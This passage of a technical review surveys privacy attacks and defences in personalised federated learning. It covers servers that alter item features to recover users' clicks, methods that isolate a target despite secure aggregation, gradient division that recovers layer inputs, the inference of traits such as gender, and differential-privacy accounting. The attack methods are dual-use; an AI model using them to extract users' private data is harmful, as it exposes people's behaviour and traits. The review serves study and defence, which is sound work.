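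This seems to conflict with Deng and colleagues' finding that gradient inversion does badly when the user embedding is private. The likely explanation is that the server here has many numbers to test each guess against. In the Fed-NCF experiment, it looks for one yes or no per item, and the device sends back 64 changed numbers for that item, so few wrong answers fit even though the user embedding is hidden.

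The conditions also favoured the attacker. Pham and colleagues started each simulated user with a randomly initialised network and user embedding, then trained them for 20 passes over the data. This resembles the first round of training, when updates leak the most. The server also had the learning rate and the number of passes, which the operator of such a system would normally know.

### Rankers: making each item leave its own mark

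The example of altered items comes from search. In *online learning to rank*, a search engine improves the order of its results by learning from users' clicks. In the federated version, each device trains a shared ranking model on its own user's clicks. The server describes each result with a list of numbers called features, such as how often the search words occur in the page, and the device trains the model on the features it receives.

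With genuine features, many results influence the same weights, and their effects mix. RAIFLE's first way of separating them is *fingerprinting*. Pham and colleagues give an example with three items, each with three features. The server keeps only the first feature of the first item, the second feature of the second and the third feature of the third, and sets the rest to zero. The simplest ranker multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products, so a weight changes only if its feature is not zero. Each weight's change therefore depends on only one item. If the model's predictions lie between 0 and 1, a user who clicks only the second result will raise the second weight and lower the other two.

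With fingerprinting, a device can easily spot the zeros, and the server runs out of features if there are more items than features. The second method, *noise injection*, replaces all the features with random numbers. The server knows these numbers exactly because it generated them, and it can store a single random seed per user instead of the numbers.

Some algebra explains why random features are better than real ones. Let X be the table of features, with one row per item, let s be the model's scores, and let G be the gradient that the device sends after one step on the squared error. Pham and colleagues show that the clicks are then

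y = s − ½ (XXᵀ)⁻¹ X G,

and the server knows everything on the right-hand side. The inverse exists only if there are at least as many features as items and no item's features are a combination of the other items' features. Real features overlap heavily, since a page that scores high on one measure of relevance tends to score high on others. Random rows almost never overlap in this way. The same algebra explains why large numbers of items make the attack harder.

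The ranking method in the experiments learns from pairs of results, so the formula doesn't apply exactly, and the server has to search. The devices trained on simulated clicks for 4 to 48 queries, with up to ten results per query. Of the two datasets, MQ2007 has 46 features and MSLR-WEB10K has 136. These are the AUC scores for simulated users who browse for information (0.5 is chance).

| Shared ranker, and queries per device | Genuine features | Random features |
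|---|---|---|
| MQ2007, linear, 4 queries | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| MQ2007, linear, 16 queries | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| MQ2007, network with 16 hidden units, 16 queries | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| MSLR-WEB10K, linear, 12 queries | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| MSLR-WEB10K, linear, 48 queries | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| MSLR-WEB10K, network with 16 hidden units, 48 queries | 0.50 | 0.91 |

On MSLR-WEB10K, a passive server learned almost nothing, while a server that altered the features recovered most of the clicks. The linear ranker protected users somewhat when there were many more results than weights, as with 16 queries (about 160 results) and 46 features. The network has more weights, which gave the altering server more values from which to infer clicks.

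The server needs to control most of the features. On MSLR-WEB10K, its AUC against the same network with 48 queries was 0.50 when it could replace only half of them and 0.51 when it could replace three-quarters. The attack worked better on MQ2007, where the corresponding AUCs against the network with 16 queries were 0.67 and 0.90.

In some systems the server cannot set the features. Pham and colleagues simulated an app that shows people images to vote up or down. Each device computes the features itself with a standard image-recognition network. The server altered the images slightly so that the network's output resembled random noise. This helped the attack less, mainly because ordinary gradient inversion already did well. Against a small ranking network with four images for every feature, AUC rose from 0.92 to 0.98 with one image-recognition network and from 0.78 to 0.92 with another. The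 alterations left faint visible artefacts. The experiment assumed that one person votes on at least 512 images, and on more than 5,000 in the largest setting.

The service can remain usable during an attack like this. When 20% to 40% of devices trained on random features, the shared ranker's quality fell by only about 5% to 10%. Without secure aggregation, the server could avoid this loss by discarding the updates from the devices it targeted.

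### Getting past secure aggregation and private retrieval

With secure aggregation, the server receives only the sum of users' updates, but a server that controls the items can still isolate one person's update. It sends random features to that person and all-zero features to everyone else. The weights attached to zero features do not change, so the sum is the target's update. The server can also split the features among several targets and read each one's update from a different part of the sum.

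Pham and colleagues simulated this on MQ2007, with four queries per device and the linear ranker. They also had every device add noise calibrated to a local privacy budget before the summation.

| Attacker's AUC | 10 devices | 100 devices | 1,000 devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Budget of 700 per device | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Budget of 300 per device | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
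| Budget of 100 per device | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Without noise, secure aggregation gave no protection, however many people took part. With noise, the other devices always added theirs to the sum, and a thousand of them nearly hid the target, even though each device's privacy budget was far too large to give much protection by itself. This protection depends on the other devices being real, because a server that could fill the round with fake devices would add no noise for them.

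*Private information retrieval* is cryptography that lets a device fetch an item without revealing to the server which one. RAIFLE argues that fingerprinting defeats this protection too. The server gives one item a feature that is zero for every other item. If the matching weight changes, the user must have fetched that item and trained on it. The paper does not test this attack and notes that noise would blur the signal. It also considers private retrieval too resource-intensive for wide use at present.

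### A theorem about one model and measurements on several

Both attacks use zeros, with opposite effects. In a ranker, an item's features are fixed inputs, and the device sends changes to the weights that multiply them, so a zero feature produces no change to its weight. In London's recommender, the item embedding is itself the shared parameter, and its gradient is a multiple of the user's vector, so a zero embedding produces a clear copy of that vector. Under secure aggregation, the server therefore could not isolate a target in a dot-product recommender by sending zeros to everyone else, because the other devices would send back their own vectors. The server would need another method, or fake devices.

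Neither paper measures what a server gains by altering what it sends when part of the model stays private. RAIFLE's recommender experiment kept part of the model private, but the server altered nothing, and in its ranking experiments the server altered the items while the devices shared the whole model. London's theorem covers an altering server and a private vector together, but only for a linear model and without measurements. The passive results on Fed-NCF were so close to complete recovery that alteration could hardly have improved them. A server might gain more from alteration against recommenders defended by noise, penalties or aggregation, but neither paper tests that case with a private user embedding.

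### What might stop it

Noise worked against RAIFLE in a single upload, but it made the rankings worse. Pham and colleagues measured both effects on MSLR-WEB10K with the linear ranker. The last column is NDCG@10, a standard score for the quality of the top ten results, where 1 is a perfect ordering.

| Privacy budget for one upload | Attacker's AUC, altered features | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|
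| No noise | 0.80 | 0.315 |
| 500 | 0.62 | 0.301 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.298 |
| 20 | 0.52 | 0.280 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.228 |

A budget of 20 left the attacker close to guessing and reduced ranking quality by about 11%. The trade-off was worse for a small network, whose quality fell from 0.282 to 0.218 at a budget of 100. On Fed-NCF, the attacker's AUC was 0.74 on MovieLens and 0.90 on Steam at a budget of 500, and 0.52 and 0.56 at a budget of 20. London's theorem covers a server that queries a device repeatedly, while the RAIFLE experiments give the server one noisy upload. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that a noise level should come with a limit on how often a device will answer.

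Devices could also check the items they receive by comparing cryptographic fingerprints with one another, to make sure that everyone has the same version. But different users see different items, the comparison can itself reveal what someone looked at, and it fails if the server alters the items in the same way for everybody. A device could instead look for zeros or suspiciously random features, but a server could respond by blending the noise with genuine values. Pham and colleagues plotted the gradients from altered and unaltered items and found a visible difference in the text-ranking experiment, but not with images.

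Later work on both attacks and defences focuses on detection. *Hear No Evil* (2025), which studies defences against servers that manipulate the model, points out that a device training on a manipulated model contributes little to the shared one, so the attack disrupts the training that is meant to conceal it. It adds that several local training steps weaken such attacks. In *MAUI* (2025), the attacking server receives updates only for a network's final layers and may send only weights that an anomaly detector would not flag, which would rule out London's catalogue of zeros.

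A device could also send less. In one ranking method that predates RAIFLE, each device reports a single number, which measures how well a randomly varied ranker performs on that device's clicks. RAIFLE's search cannot work backwards from this number in the usual way, but such methods tend to rank less well. Pham and colleagues also suggest that users could run RAIFLE on their own updates before sending them. A successful reconstruction would be a warning, but a failed one would prove little because the server might have a better attack.

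They think a private component can make a device rely less on the shared model and leave it with less to send, but their own Fed-NCF results show that a private user embedding does not prevent reconstruction. They see more promise in also giving each user private item embeddings, as *Federated Recommendation with Additive Personalization* (2023) does in FedRAP. The server would then have more unknowns to estimate than there are items, but they did not test this.

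The argument from counting unknowns is weaker than it looks, at least for a model that scores items with a dot product. Let c be an item's shared embedding and d the user's private addition, and suppose the model turns u·(c + d) into a probability P of a click. With log loss, the gradient for c is (P − y)u, where y is now 1 for a click and 0 for a negative sample. Since P lies between 0 and 1, a training step moves clicked items along u and negative samples in the opposite direction. The private addition affects how far each shared embedding moves but cannot reverse its direction. After one step, the items would form two groups that had moved in opposite directions. With four negative samples for every click, the server could identify the clicks as the smaller group without knowing anything about d.

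## Experiments: private layers in neural networks

In most recommenders, the private part is a single vector per user, while in other neural networks it is usually a few layers. How much those layers hide depends on which other layers the device sends, because the gradients of some layers reveal the input to those layers.

### What one layer's gradient reveals

Dividing one gradient by another recovered a private user embedding from a recommender's shared network. The same division recovers the input to other fully connected layers, which apply their weights to the whole input at once. If the input is x, then output j is

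yⱼ = wⱼ·x + bⱼ.

Let δⱼ be the rate at which the network's error changes when yⱼ changes. The gradient for the weights wⱼ is δⱼx and the gradient for the bias bⱼ is δⱼ, so a server that receives both can divide:

δⱼx / δⱼ = x.

Wu, Hayat and colleagues (2022) give this derivation in *Concealing Sensitive Samples against Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*. For a single example, the division returns the layer's exact input if at least one bias gradient is nonzero.

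Keeping the head private does not prevent this, because the layers after a fully connected layer affect its gradients only through δⱼ, which cancels. If the first shared layer is fully connected and takes raw data, such as a patient's test results, the server can recover that data without knowing anything about the layers on the device.

Training on a batch of examples gives some protection, because the division then returns a blend in which each input is weighted by its δⱼ. But the blend may still be close to one example. Suppose a one-layer network sorts pictures of animals, and a device trains on a cat picture with pixels (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) and a dog picture with pixels (0.8, 0.2, 0.6). The network gives "cat" a probability of 0.1 for the first picture and 0.05 for the second. With log loss, δ for the "cat" output is the probability minus the true value, so it is −0.9 for the cat picture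 and 0.05 for the dog picture. The gradients add up to (−0.14, −0.80, −0.33) for the weights and −0.85 for the bias. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives about (0.16, 0.94, 0.39), which is almost the cat picture. As Wu and colleagues explain, this tends to happen when only one example in the batch belongs to a class.

With plain gradient descent, the update to a first layer is a mix of the raw inputs. Extra local training changes only the proportions of that mix, because the inputs stay the same.

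Most image networks begin with convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights to every patch of the picture. Division then gives an average of patches, which is much less useful to an attacker, so attacks on images usually search for the data by gradient inversion. The search has to simulate the whole network, and a private head makes this harder because the attacker has to guess the head's function as well as the picture.

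When devices share the head and keep the encoder, as in LG-FedAvg, the server can usually recover the compact description that the encoder produced, because the head usually consists of fully connected layers and dividing their gradients returns their input. The signs of the last layer's gradients also reveal the labels, as they revealed gender in FedAU2. The server would struggle to turn the description back into a picture unless the devices had sent it their encoders earlier, as Liang and colleagues' devices did.

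### Which layers leak most

Mo, Borovykh and colleagues (2021) compared layers in *Quantifying and Localizing Usable Information Leakage from Neural Network Gradients*. They used three image networks and a text classifier, with six public datasets. Their measure, *usable information*, is how much a given set of attackers gains from seeing the gradients. For a trait such as gender, it is the average of

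ln(probability the attacker gives the true answer with the gradients) − ln(probability without them).

An attacker whose probability of success rises from 50% to 90% gains ln 1.8, or about 0.59. For pictures, this probability is the share of attempts that produce something similar enough to the original. The metric measures only what the chosen attacks can extract, so a better attack could raise any of the figures.

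The picture attacks failed when given the gradients of a single layer, so Mo and colleagues compared pairs of neighbouring layers. In the smallest network, leakage mostly fell from the first pair to the last, while in the two deeper networks it was highest in the middle. The last pair leaked least in every case. The failure on single layers is consistent with the division above, because all three attacks worked by search, and in these networks the fully connected layers come after the convolutional ones and never receive the raw picture.

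Trait leakage, by contrast, rose through the convolutional layers, peaked at the first fully connected layer and then declined. This is probably because a trait is more general than the label the network predicts but more specific than a patch of colour, so it is easiest to infer from the layer where the network assembles its high-level features.

This is a problem for personalisation that keeps only one layer private. Arivazhagan and colleagues found that FedPer was about as accurate with one private layer as with several, so a designer who looks only at accuracy could easily choose to keep just one. In a network with three fully connected layers, like the image networks here, a device that keeps only the last one still sends the layer that reveals most about people's traits, and the layer it withholds was the least useful for reconstructing pictures.

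However, the study probably understates how well a private head protects against reconstruction. Even when the attackers saw the gradients of only two layers, they knew the weights of the whole network and could simulate all of it. With a real private head, they would not know the head's weights and so could not do this.

Traits were also harder than pictures to hide by mixing in other data. When Mo and colleagues combined a person's gradients with those from ten times as much unrelated data, reconstructing the original picture became very difficult. They needed 30 to 50 times as much to hide a trait.

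### Sending only some of the numbers

Mo and colleagues also tested an attacker who saw only a fraction of each layer's gradients. With 5% of them, or even 1% in the most revealing layers, the attacker could still learn a great deal about the race of the people in the photographs. Sending fewer parameters from the device therefore does little to protect such traits.

Sharing only a random selection of a model's parameters may be a better defence against reconstruction. *Decentralized Federated Learning by Partial Message Exchange* (Sha, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for PaME, a method with no server. Each device sends a random selection of its model's parameters to some of its neighbours, which fill the gaps with their own values. The analysis assumes a passive observer who sees these partial messages for a limited number of rounds. It represents the observer's knowledge as an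 incomplete table of how strongly each parameter depends on the private data, and links the risk of reconstruction to how much of that information the observer receives.

In a simplified linear case, a message with 1,000 parameters gives the observer at most 1,000 equations. If the picture has 3,000 unknown values, at least 2,000 dimensions of it remain undetermined. The observer would have to fill them in from general knowledge of what pictures look like, which modern attacks do increasingly well.

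The limit on the number of rounds also matters, because a neighbour that receives a fresh random 10% of the parameters in every round will have seen about 88% of them at least once after 20 rounds. The model changes between rounds, but the training data stay the same. A private head hides the same parameters in every round, so observing more rounds never reveals them directly. Sha and colleagues suggest combining partial messages with noise or secure aggregation where the application needs more privacy.

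### Gender from a phone in a pocket

The most direct test of private layers is *Privacy Assessment of Federated Learning using Private Personalized Layers*, by Jourdan, Boutet and Frindel (2021). The task was to recognise what people were doing, such as walking, jogging or climbing stairs, from the motion sensors of a phone in their front pocket. The two datasets were MotionSense, which covers 24 people, and MobiAct, which covers 58. The network had two convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. Devices sent only the convolutional layers and kept the rest, as in FedPer.

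The attacker ran the server and wanted to know each person's gender and whether their body mass index was above 25. It was an active attack:

1. Each device trained on 80% of its data and sent its update.
2. The server averaged only the models from one group, for example the women, and sent the result to everyone.
3. Each device trained this model on its remaining data and sent it back.
4. The server trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on 80% of the replies and tested it on the others.

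A man's data should shift a model trained on women's data in a different direction than a woman's data would, which makes the groups easier to separate. The datasets are balanced, so random guessing is right half the time.

| | Whole network shared | Upper layers private | Whole network shared, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising activities, MotionSense | Baseline | About 1 point better | About 10 points worse |
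| Recognising activities, MobiAct | Baseline | About 7 points better | About 6 points worse |
| Rounds to reach 90% accuracy, MotionSense | 100 | 12 | Did not converge |
| Inferring gender or overweight | About 90% for gender on MotionSense | 10 to 20 points lower | Up to 12 points lower |

Private layers improved both the service and the privacy, which few defences in this field do. But they lowered the attacker's accuracy by only 10 to 20 points from 90%, so the attacker could still correctly infer the gender of at least 70% of the people in MotionSense.

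Private layers were better at hiding who had taken part in training. In the test, half the people trained normally, then the server sent the averaged model to everybody and used a random forest to work out from the replies who had taken part. With private layers, its accuracy on MotionSense fell close to 50%, about the same as guessing.

### Do private layers protect better than noise?

Jourdan and colleagues concluded that private layers offer a better trade-off than local differential privacy. On MotionSense, private layers lowered the attack's accuracy on traits by 5 to 10 points more than noise did. The dataset has only 24 people, so that difference amounts to one or two of them. The researchers repeated each experiment ten times, which averages out random variation in training but not the effect of which people were in the dataset.

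The comparison also used only one noise level. The devices added Gaussian noise, N(0, 0.01), to their updates, and the paper reports no privacy budget or cap on update size. The strength of this noise depends on how large the updates are, but it was enough to stop the model converging. Weaker noise might have preserved much more accuracy, and capping the updates might have allowed less noise for the same protection. One setting cannot show how the two defences compare in general, and nobody tested private layers and noise together.

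Part of the drop in the attack's success may have occurred because the attack suited the full network better than the split one. The random forest had fixed settings and used a representation of network layers from earlier work on fully connected networks. When devices keep all their fully connected layers, it has only convolutional layers to examine. The attack also used only one reply from each person, although training could last up to 200 rounds.

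In other ways the attacker had more help than a real server would. It knew the traits of 80% of the people whose replies it studied, compared with 10% or 20% in the recommender experiments. It also had to know which users were women to average only their models. These advantages make the remaining leak look worse than it might be in practice, but the weaknesses of the random forest make the protection look better, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

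### Rebuilding the model a device would have trained alone

In *Local Model Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning and their Uses*, Driouich, Neglia and colleagues (2022) use many updates that a server has stored from one device to reconstruct the model the device would have ended up with if it had trained alone. This *local model* tends to fit the device owner's data very closely, so it reveals more about the owner than the shared model does.

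The attack works because a device would leave its own ideal model unchanged. Suppose the model has one parameter. The device receives the value 1 and returns 1.8, and later receives 2 and returns 2.4. The change fell from 0.8 to 0.4 when the received value rose by 1, so it would reach zero at 3. The device's ideal model must be 3, although the device never sent that number.

For linear regression with d parameters, Driouich and colleagues proved that d + 1 exchanges are enough to recover the local model exactly if the device uses all its data in every step, no matter how many local steps it takes. If the device trains on random batches, the recovered model is approximate, and its error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of exchanges.

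For neural networks, the attacker trains a second network to predict how the device will change the model it receives, then searches for the model with the smallest predicted change. In the experiments, ten clients trained a three-layer network for 1,000 rounds, and the attacker saw 100 of those rounds. The table compares the reconstructed model with the last model the client returned and with the results of the best earlier attacks, which work directly on gradients or on returned models.

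| | Earlier attack | Client's last returned model | Reconstructed local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the client's true local model, census records | – | 68.6% | 88.4% |
| Accuracy in inferring the gender in a record, census records | 67.6% | 62.1% | 73.1% |
| Similarity of reconstructed faces to the originals | 26.1% | 24.3% | 34.3% |
| Accuracy in naming the client that holds a record, census records | 77.6% | 61.0% | 79.4% |

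The improvement is modest in each row, but the attack remains effective in conditions that usually protect people. As clients' datasets grew, the earlier attack's accuracy on the census records fell from 77% to 61%, while the new attack's accuracy stayed stable. Larger batches and more local training did not weaken the face reconstructions either. In the gender test, the attacker already knew every other entry in each record, far more than the server knew about anyone in Jourdan and colleagues' experiment.

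All of these clients sent their whole model, so the study did not test private layers. A private head would interfere with the first step of the attack, because the device's update would depend on the state of its head as well as on the model it received. Early in training, the same incoming model could produce different updates. Once the head has settled, the update depends almost entirely on what the server sent. A server that waited until then might reconstruct the version of the shared layers that best suits one person. It would still lack the head, but the difference between that version and the layers everyone shares would show how that person differs from everybody else.

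### Sharing answers instead of parameters

Some designs keep the entire network on the device. The devices agree on a set of public, unlabelled examples, and each one sends the server its model's raw scores, called logits, for those examples. The server averages the scores, and every device trains its own model to match the average. Parameters and gradients never leave the device, so an attacker has no gradients to divide or invert.

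*Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the server can still copy a victim's model. The server trains its own network to match the victim's scores on the public examples, combining scores from the last few rounds and giving more weight to the most recent. The server doesn't need to know the victim's architecture or data.

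In one experiment, ten clients trained on photographs of house numbers. When the public examples were also house numbers, the copy recognised 71.25% of test images and the victim 71.11%. Both did much worse when the public examples were unrelated photographs of animals and vehicles, but the copy still matched the victim, with 53.78% against 53.57%. Unrelated public data therefore protected the model only by making it less useful.

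Wan and colleagues treat the copy's accuracy as the measure of lost privacy, which is a generous reading of the result. Each client held a random share of the same kind of images, so all ten models had learned the same task. A copy that classifies house numbers as accurately as the victim's model may therefore contain nothing specific to that client. The server could perhaps have trained an equally good model from the averaged scores it also held, without singling anyone out, but the experiments compared the attack only with other ways of copying one victim.

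The copy could matter more as a first step towards attacking a person's data. Driouich and colleagues showed that a good approximation of someone's model improves such attacks, and Wan and colleagues suggest using the copy this way, for example to infer whether a particular record was in the training data. Wan and colleagues did not test such attacks, so their experiments do not establish how much of a person's data a server could recover from scores alone.

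Their defence shows how hard it is to make the copy less accurate without also harming the client's model. Each device alters its scores in the direction that should mislead a copier most. At a setting that limited the copy to about 61% accuracy, the client's own accuracy dropped by about 12 points, to roughly 59%. The defence worked better than ordinary noise, but the copy was still as accurate as the client's model.

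### Private prompts

Large pre-trained models have encouraged a much smaller kind of personalisation, in which devices leave the model frozen and train only a *prompt*, a short series of vectors that the model reads along with its normal input. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2026) propose one such system, FedSEPT, in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Prompt Tuning under Data Heterogeneity*. FedSEPT uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text.

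Each device builds four prompts, each by multiplying a small table of shared numbers by a fixed public table and adding a private component. A private router sets the weight of each prompt for each picture. The device adds noise during training, then uploads only the small shared tables, which contain 1,024 numbers in total, compared with 8,192 for a conventional shared prompt of the same length.

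Wang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell which pet photographs a device had trained on. An attacker who saw only the uploads had an AUC between 0.449 and 0.502 across the privacy budgets, which is no better than guessing. A second attacker could also run photographs through the finished personal model and see the confidence of its predictions. This attacker's AUC was 0.947 when devices added no noise, and between 0.552 and 0.579 with privacy budgets from 0.25 to 1.

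The first attacker's near-chance result is weak evidence about what the uploads reveal. That attacker summarised each upload by its size, the spread of its values, the share of zeros and its drift over time, and gave these figures to a simple classifier. None of them depends on the photograph in question. A stronger attacker would calculate the gradient that the photograph would produce and check whether the upload points in the same direction.

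The 0.947 may instead overstate how well the attack identifies training photographs. Each device in this test held different breeds, and the photographs it had not trained on came from other devices. A personal model is more confident about its owner's breeds, so the attacker could score well by recognising the breed without knowing whether the model was trained on that particular photograph. A server could not normally run this attack, because it lacks the private component and the router. Someone with access to the phone could, and so could anyone if the owner made the personal model available as a service.

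The formal guarantee has a gap because the device trains the private component, without noise, on the same photographs it uses to compute the uploads. The proof assumes that a photograph can influence the uploads only through its own gradient, which the device caps and masks with noise. But each photograph also influences the private component, which the device uses to compute the gradients of the other photographs. One photograph can therefore slightly change every gradient in the batch, and the noise is not large enough to hide that change. The guarantee would hold as stated if the private component did not depend on the data.

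Wang and colleagues also tried gradient inversion on four devices with four photographs each. Without noise, 15 of the 16 reconstructions had the right class, but they did not look like the originals. A typical pixel was wrong by about a third of the range from black to white. This fits the size of the upload, since about a thousand numbers cannot determine some 150,000 pixel values but can easily be enough to identify a beagle. With noise at a privacy budget of 1, none of the reconstructions had the right class.

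### Personal models for small groups

Personalisation can also mean that similar people share a model. In the Iterative Federated Clustering Algorithm (IFCA), the server keeps several complete models. Each device tries them all, trains the one that fits its data best and returns it. Only the data stays on the device, and the server learns which group the device belongs to from the model it chose.

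Jung, Biswas and Palamidessi (2025) found that this exposes small groups. In *Mitigating Membership Inference Vulnerability in Personalized Federated Learning*, they divided 200 participants into a majority and a minority and rotated the two groups' handwritten digits by different angles. The attacker trained imitation models on separate images to learn how a model's confidence differs between images it was trained on and images it wasn't, then applied this to the real models.

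| Minority's share of participants | Attack accuracy on the minority's model |
|---|---|
| 10% | 81% |
| 30% | 63% |
| 50% | 52% |

With a minority of 10%, the attack on the majority's model was right only 51.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The minority's model was trained on only 5,000 images, 250 from each participant, and memorised more about each one. Averaging over many people is one of the main protections in federated learning, and dividing people into groups weakens this protection. FedEmbed's shared heads, which also serve groups of like-minded users, could have the same weakness, although FedEmbed can add noise to them.

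The proposed remedy, IFCA-MIR, has the server attack its own models and publish the results, so that each device can weigh how well a model fits against how much it leaks. In the experiment, this reduced the number of participants whose model leaked more than their assigned limit. But average attack accuracy on the minority's model rose from 76.1% to 79.1% on handwritten digits, and slightly on the two other datasets. The cautious members had moved to the majority's model, leaving fewer people on the minority's. The remedy therefore protects people who are willing to use a model that suits them less well, but somewhat reduces privacy for those who stay. It also relies on a trustworthy server, or else on devices that can run the attack themselves.

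### An attack built for a private head

In these experiments, general facts about a person were harder to hide than the exact data. FedSEPT's uploads revealed the breed but not the photograph. Mo and colleagues needed far more mixing to hide a trait than to hide a picture, and gender could still be inferred well above chance with Jourdan and colleagues' private layers. A split that prevents reconstruction can therefore still allow profiling.

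None of the experiments included an attack designed for a network with a private head. Such an attack would probably start with the server training a substitute head on public or volunteered examples. The server could then combine this head with the shared layers it already has and simulate a device's training. The substitute would be fairly accurate where labels mean the same thing to everyone, as with walking and jogging, but much worse where they are personal, as with FedPer's ratings of photographs.

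The recommender experiments give some reason to expect this to work. Yuan and colleagues' server succeeded using an arbitrary user embedding, and Deng and colleagues' attacker succeeded without knowing the user embedding by combining several gradients. But private layers contain many more unknown numbers than a user embedding, so the same approach might need more updates or fail.

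## Protecting the shared part: noise, aggregation and encryption

A better attack could overturn any reassuring result in these experiments. Differential privacy covers every attack, including those nobody has thought of, but a model with a local part needs its own version of the guarantee. Cryptography instead hides each device's update from the server and leaves the combined result exact.

### Why the local part needs no noise

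Ordinary differential privacy requires that everything an algorithm releases barely depends on any one person. A personalised model cannot meet that requirement, because Ana's embedding is useless to her unless it depends heavily on her ratings. *Joint differential privacy* asks for less: whatever everybody except Ana receives must barely depend on Ana's data. Let A₋ᵢ(D) stand for everything the algorithm gives to users other than user i when it runs on the data D. For any D and D′ that differ only in user i's data, and any set S of possible outcomes,

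Pr[A₋ᵢ(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[A₋ᵢ(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The extra term δ is a small allowance for failure, often one in 100,000.

Jain, Rush and colleagues (2021), in *Differentially Private Model Personalization*, reach this guarantee through the *billboard model*. A server computes the shared part with noise and posts it for everyone to read, as if on a billboard. Each device then combines it with its own user's data. The argument has four premises:

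1. The posted shared parts, taken together over all rounds, are differentially private with respect to each user's data.
2. Each device computes its local part only from the posted parts and its own user's data.
3. The local part, and anything the device calculates with it, stays with that user.
4. Further processing of a differentially private result cannot weaken the guarantee, as long as it doesn't go back to the protected data.

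Ben's embedding depends only on his own ratings and the billboard, so anything it reveals about Ana must come from the billboard, which is already protected. The same holds if Ben, Chloe and every other user pool their embeddings to learn about Ana. Adding noise to the embeddings would therefore not protect anyone further. Google's *Differential privacy semantics for ODP*, documentation for its On-Device Personalization system, gives this reason for leaving local parameters unprotected.

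The first premise is the hardest to establish, because the noise has to cover the traces of Ana's embedding in her update. It does if the phone caps the length of the whole update, because the cap limits her influence however her embedding was produced.

The third premise is easy to break by accident. A phone might back up its local part to the server, or send predictions so that the server can fetch the right films. In the example from the start, the server knows that Film A has the embedding (2, 0) and Film B has (0, 2). If Ana's phone reports predictions of 4 and 2 for them, the server can divide each by 2 to get her embedding, (2, 1). The server can learn a good deal even from a request for her top ten films. The damage is limited to Ana, though, because Ben's data affect her predictions only through the billboard.

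On its own, the guarantee covers what other users see but not what the server sees. Jain and colleagues assume that a trusted party does the central computation or that cryptography protects it. A company that receives raw updates, adds noise and then publishes the result protects users from each other but not from the company itself.

### One record or a whole person

A privacy guarantee can cover a single record, such as one rating, or everything a user contributed. The average user in the smaller MovieLens set has 106 interactions. If a privacy budget of ε = 0.1 protects each interaction separately, the guarantee for all 106 together has a budget of 10.6, and the factor e^ε rises from 1.1 to about 40,000. *Private Alternating Least Squares* (Chien, Jain and colleagues, 2021) protects the whole user because one person's ratings are correlated and can together identify that person.

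The difference matters more when part of the model is local, because one record can affect the whole upload through the local part, as it does in FedSEPT. Capping the device's whole upload avoids this problem.

Another way to avoid this problem is to compute the update without using the private model. *Convergence-Privacy-Fairness Trade-Off in Personalized Federated Learning* (Zhao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) builds on Ditto, a method in which each device trains two complete models. The device uploads one with noise and keeps the other, which it trains to stay close to the shared model. The private model never influences the uploaded one, so individual records can be protected in the same way as in ordinary federated learning. The drawback is that every device has to train two models.

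### How repetition spends the budget

London's server could reduce a device's noise by averaging its updates, because the server's zeros made the device send the same update in every round, apart from the noise. Averaging T copies divides the noise by the square root of T, so 100 copies with a noise level of 1 are as revealing as one copy with a noise level of 0.1.

Chien and colleagues' accounting gives the same result. Let the *noise multiplier* σ be the standard deviation of the noise divided by the largest change that one user's data can make to an upload. (If the cap is 1, that change can be as large as 2, because an update can reverse direction.) For one capped upload per round, their formulas give

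ρ² = T / (2σ²) and ε = ρ² + 2ρ√ln(1/δ).

The number of rounds and the noise enter only through T/σ². With δ at one in 100,000:

| Rounds | Noise multiplier | Equivalent multiplier for one round | Privacy budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.32 | 20 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 98 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 5.3 |

In practice, updates change as the model learns, so a passive server can't remove the noise simply by averaging them. The privacy accounting still counts the full privacy loss from every round, because the guarantee has to hold against a server that keeps the update constant across rounds.

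A designer can train for fewer rounds or use each person's data less often. In the general version of their algorithm, Jain and colleagues divide the users into separate groups, one per round, so each user draws on their privacy budget only once. The same happens without deliberate grouping in a very large phone system. Zhao, Cui and colleagues calculate how many rounds work best for a given budget, since more rounds improve the model but also require more noise in each.

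Their noise formula includes a sampling ratio, which allows weaker noise when each device takes part in only some rounds. They set this ratio to one over the number of devices, but also assume that every device uploads in every round. A ratio of 1 would match that assumption, and would require about 4.5 times as much noise with 20 devices.

### How much accuracy survives

Chien and colleagues' method, DPALS, is the best-documented example for recommenders. It adapts a standard way of training matrix factorisation that alternates between two steps. With the item embeddings fixed, each user's embedding has an exact solution that depends only on that user's ratings, so this step needs no noise. With the user embeddings fixed, the solution for item j depends on two sums over the people who rated it:

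Hⱼ = λI + Σ uᵢuᵢᵀ and wⱼ = Σ rᵢⱼuᵢ, which give vⱼ = Hⱼ⁻¹wⱼ.

DPALS caps the length of each user's embedding, the size of each rating and the number of ratings per user, then adds noise to both sums before solving for vⱼ. The method suits private training because it needs few rounds. The best private models on the dataset of ten million ratings used 2 rounds, compared with 15 without privacy.

The table shows results for whole-user protection. The first measure is root-mean-square error in stars, where lower is better. The second is how many of a user's held-out films appear in the top 20 recommendations. The unprotected figure for this second measure comes from earlier work.

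| Privacy budget ε | Rating error, MovieLens 10M | Recall in the top 20, MovieLens 20M |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.785 | 0.360 |
| 20 | 0.837 | 0.344 |
| 10 | 0.853 | 0.337 |
| 5 | 0.873 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.940 | 0.312 |

At a privacy budget of 1, DPALS has about 13% lower recall than the unprotected method and 20% higher rating error. The noise defences in the attack experiments did much worse, even though some had budgets in the hundreds or no budget at all. But they had to add enough noise on each device to protect its data from the server, while DPALS adds noise once, to a sum over about 70,000 people or more.

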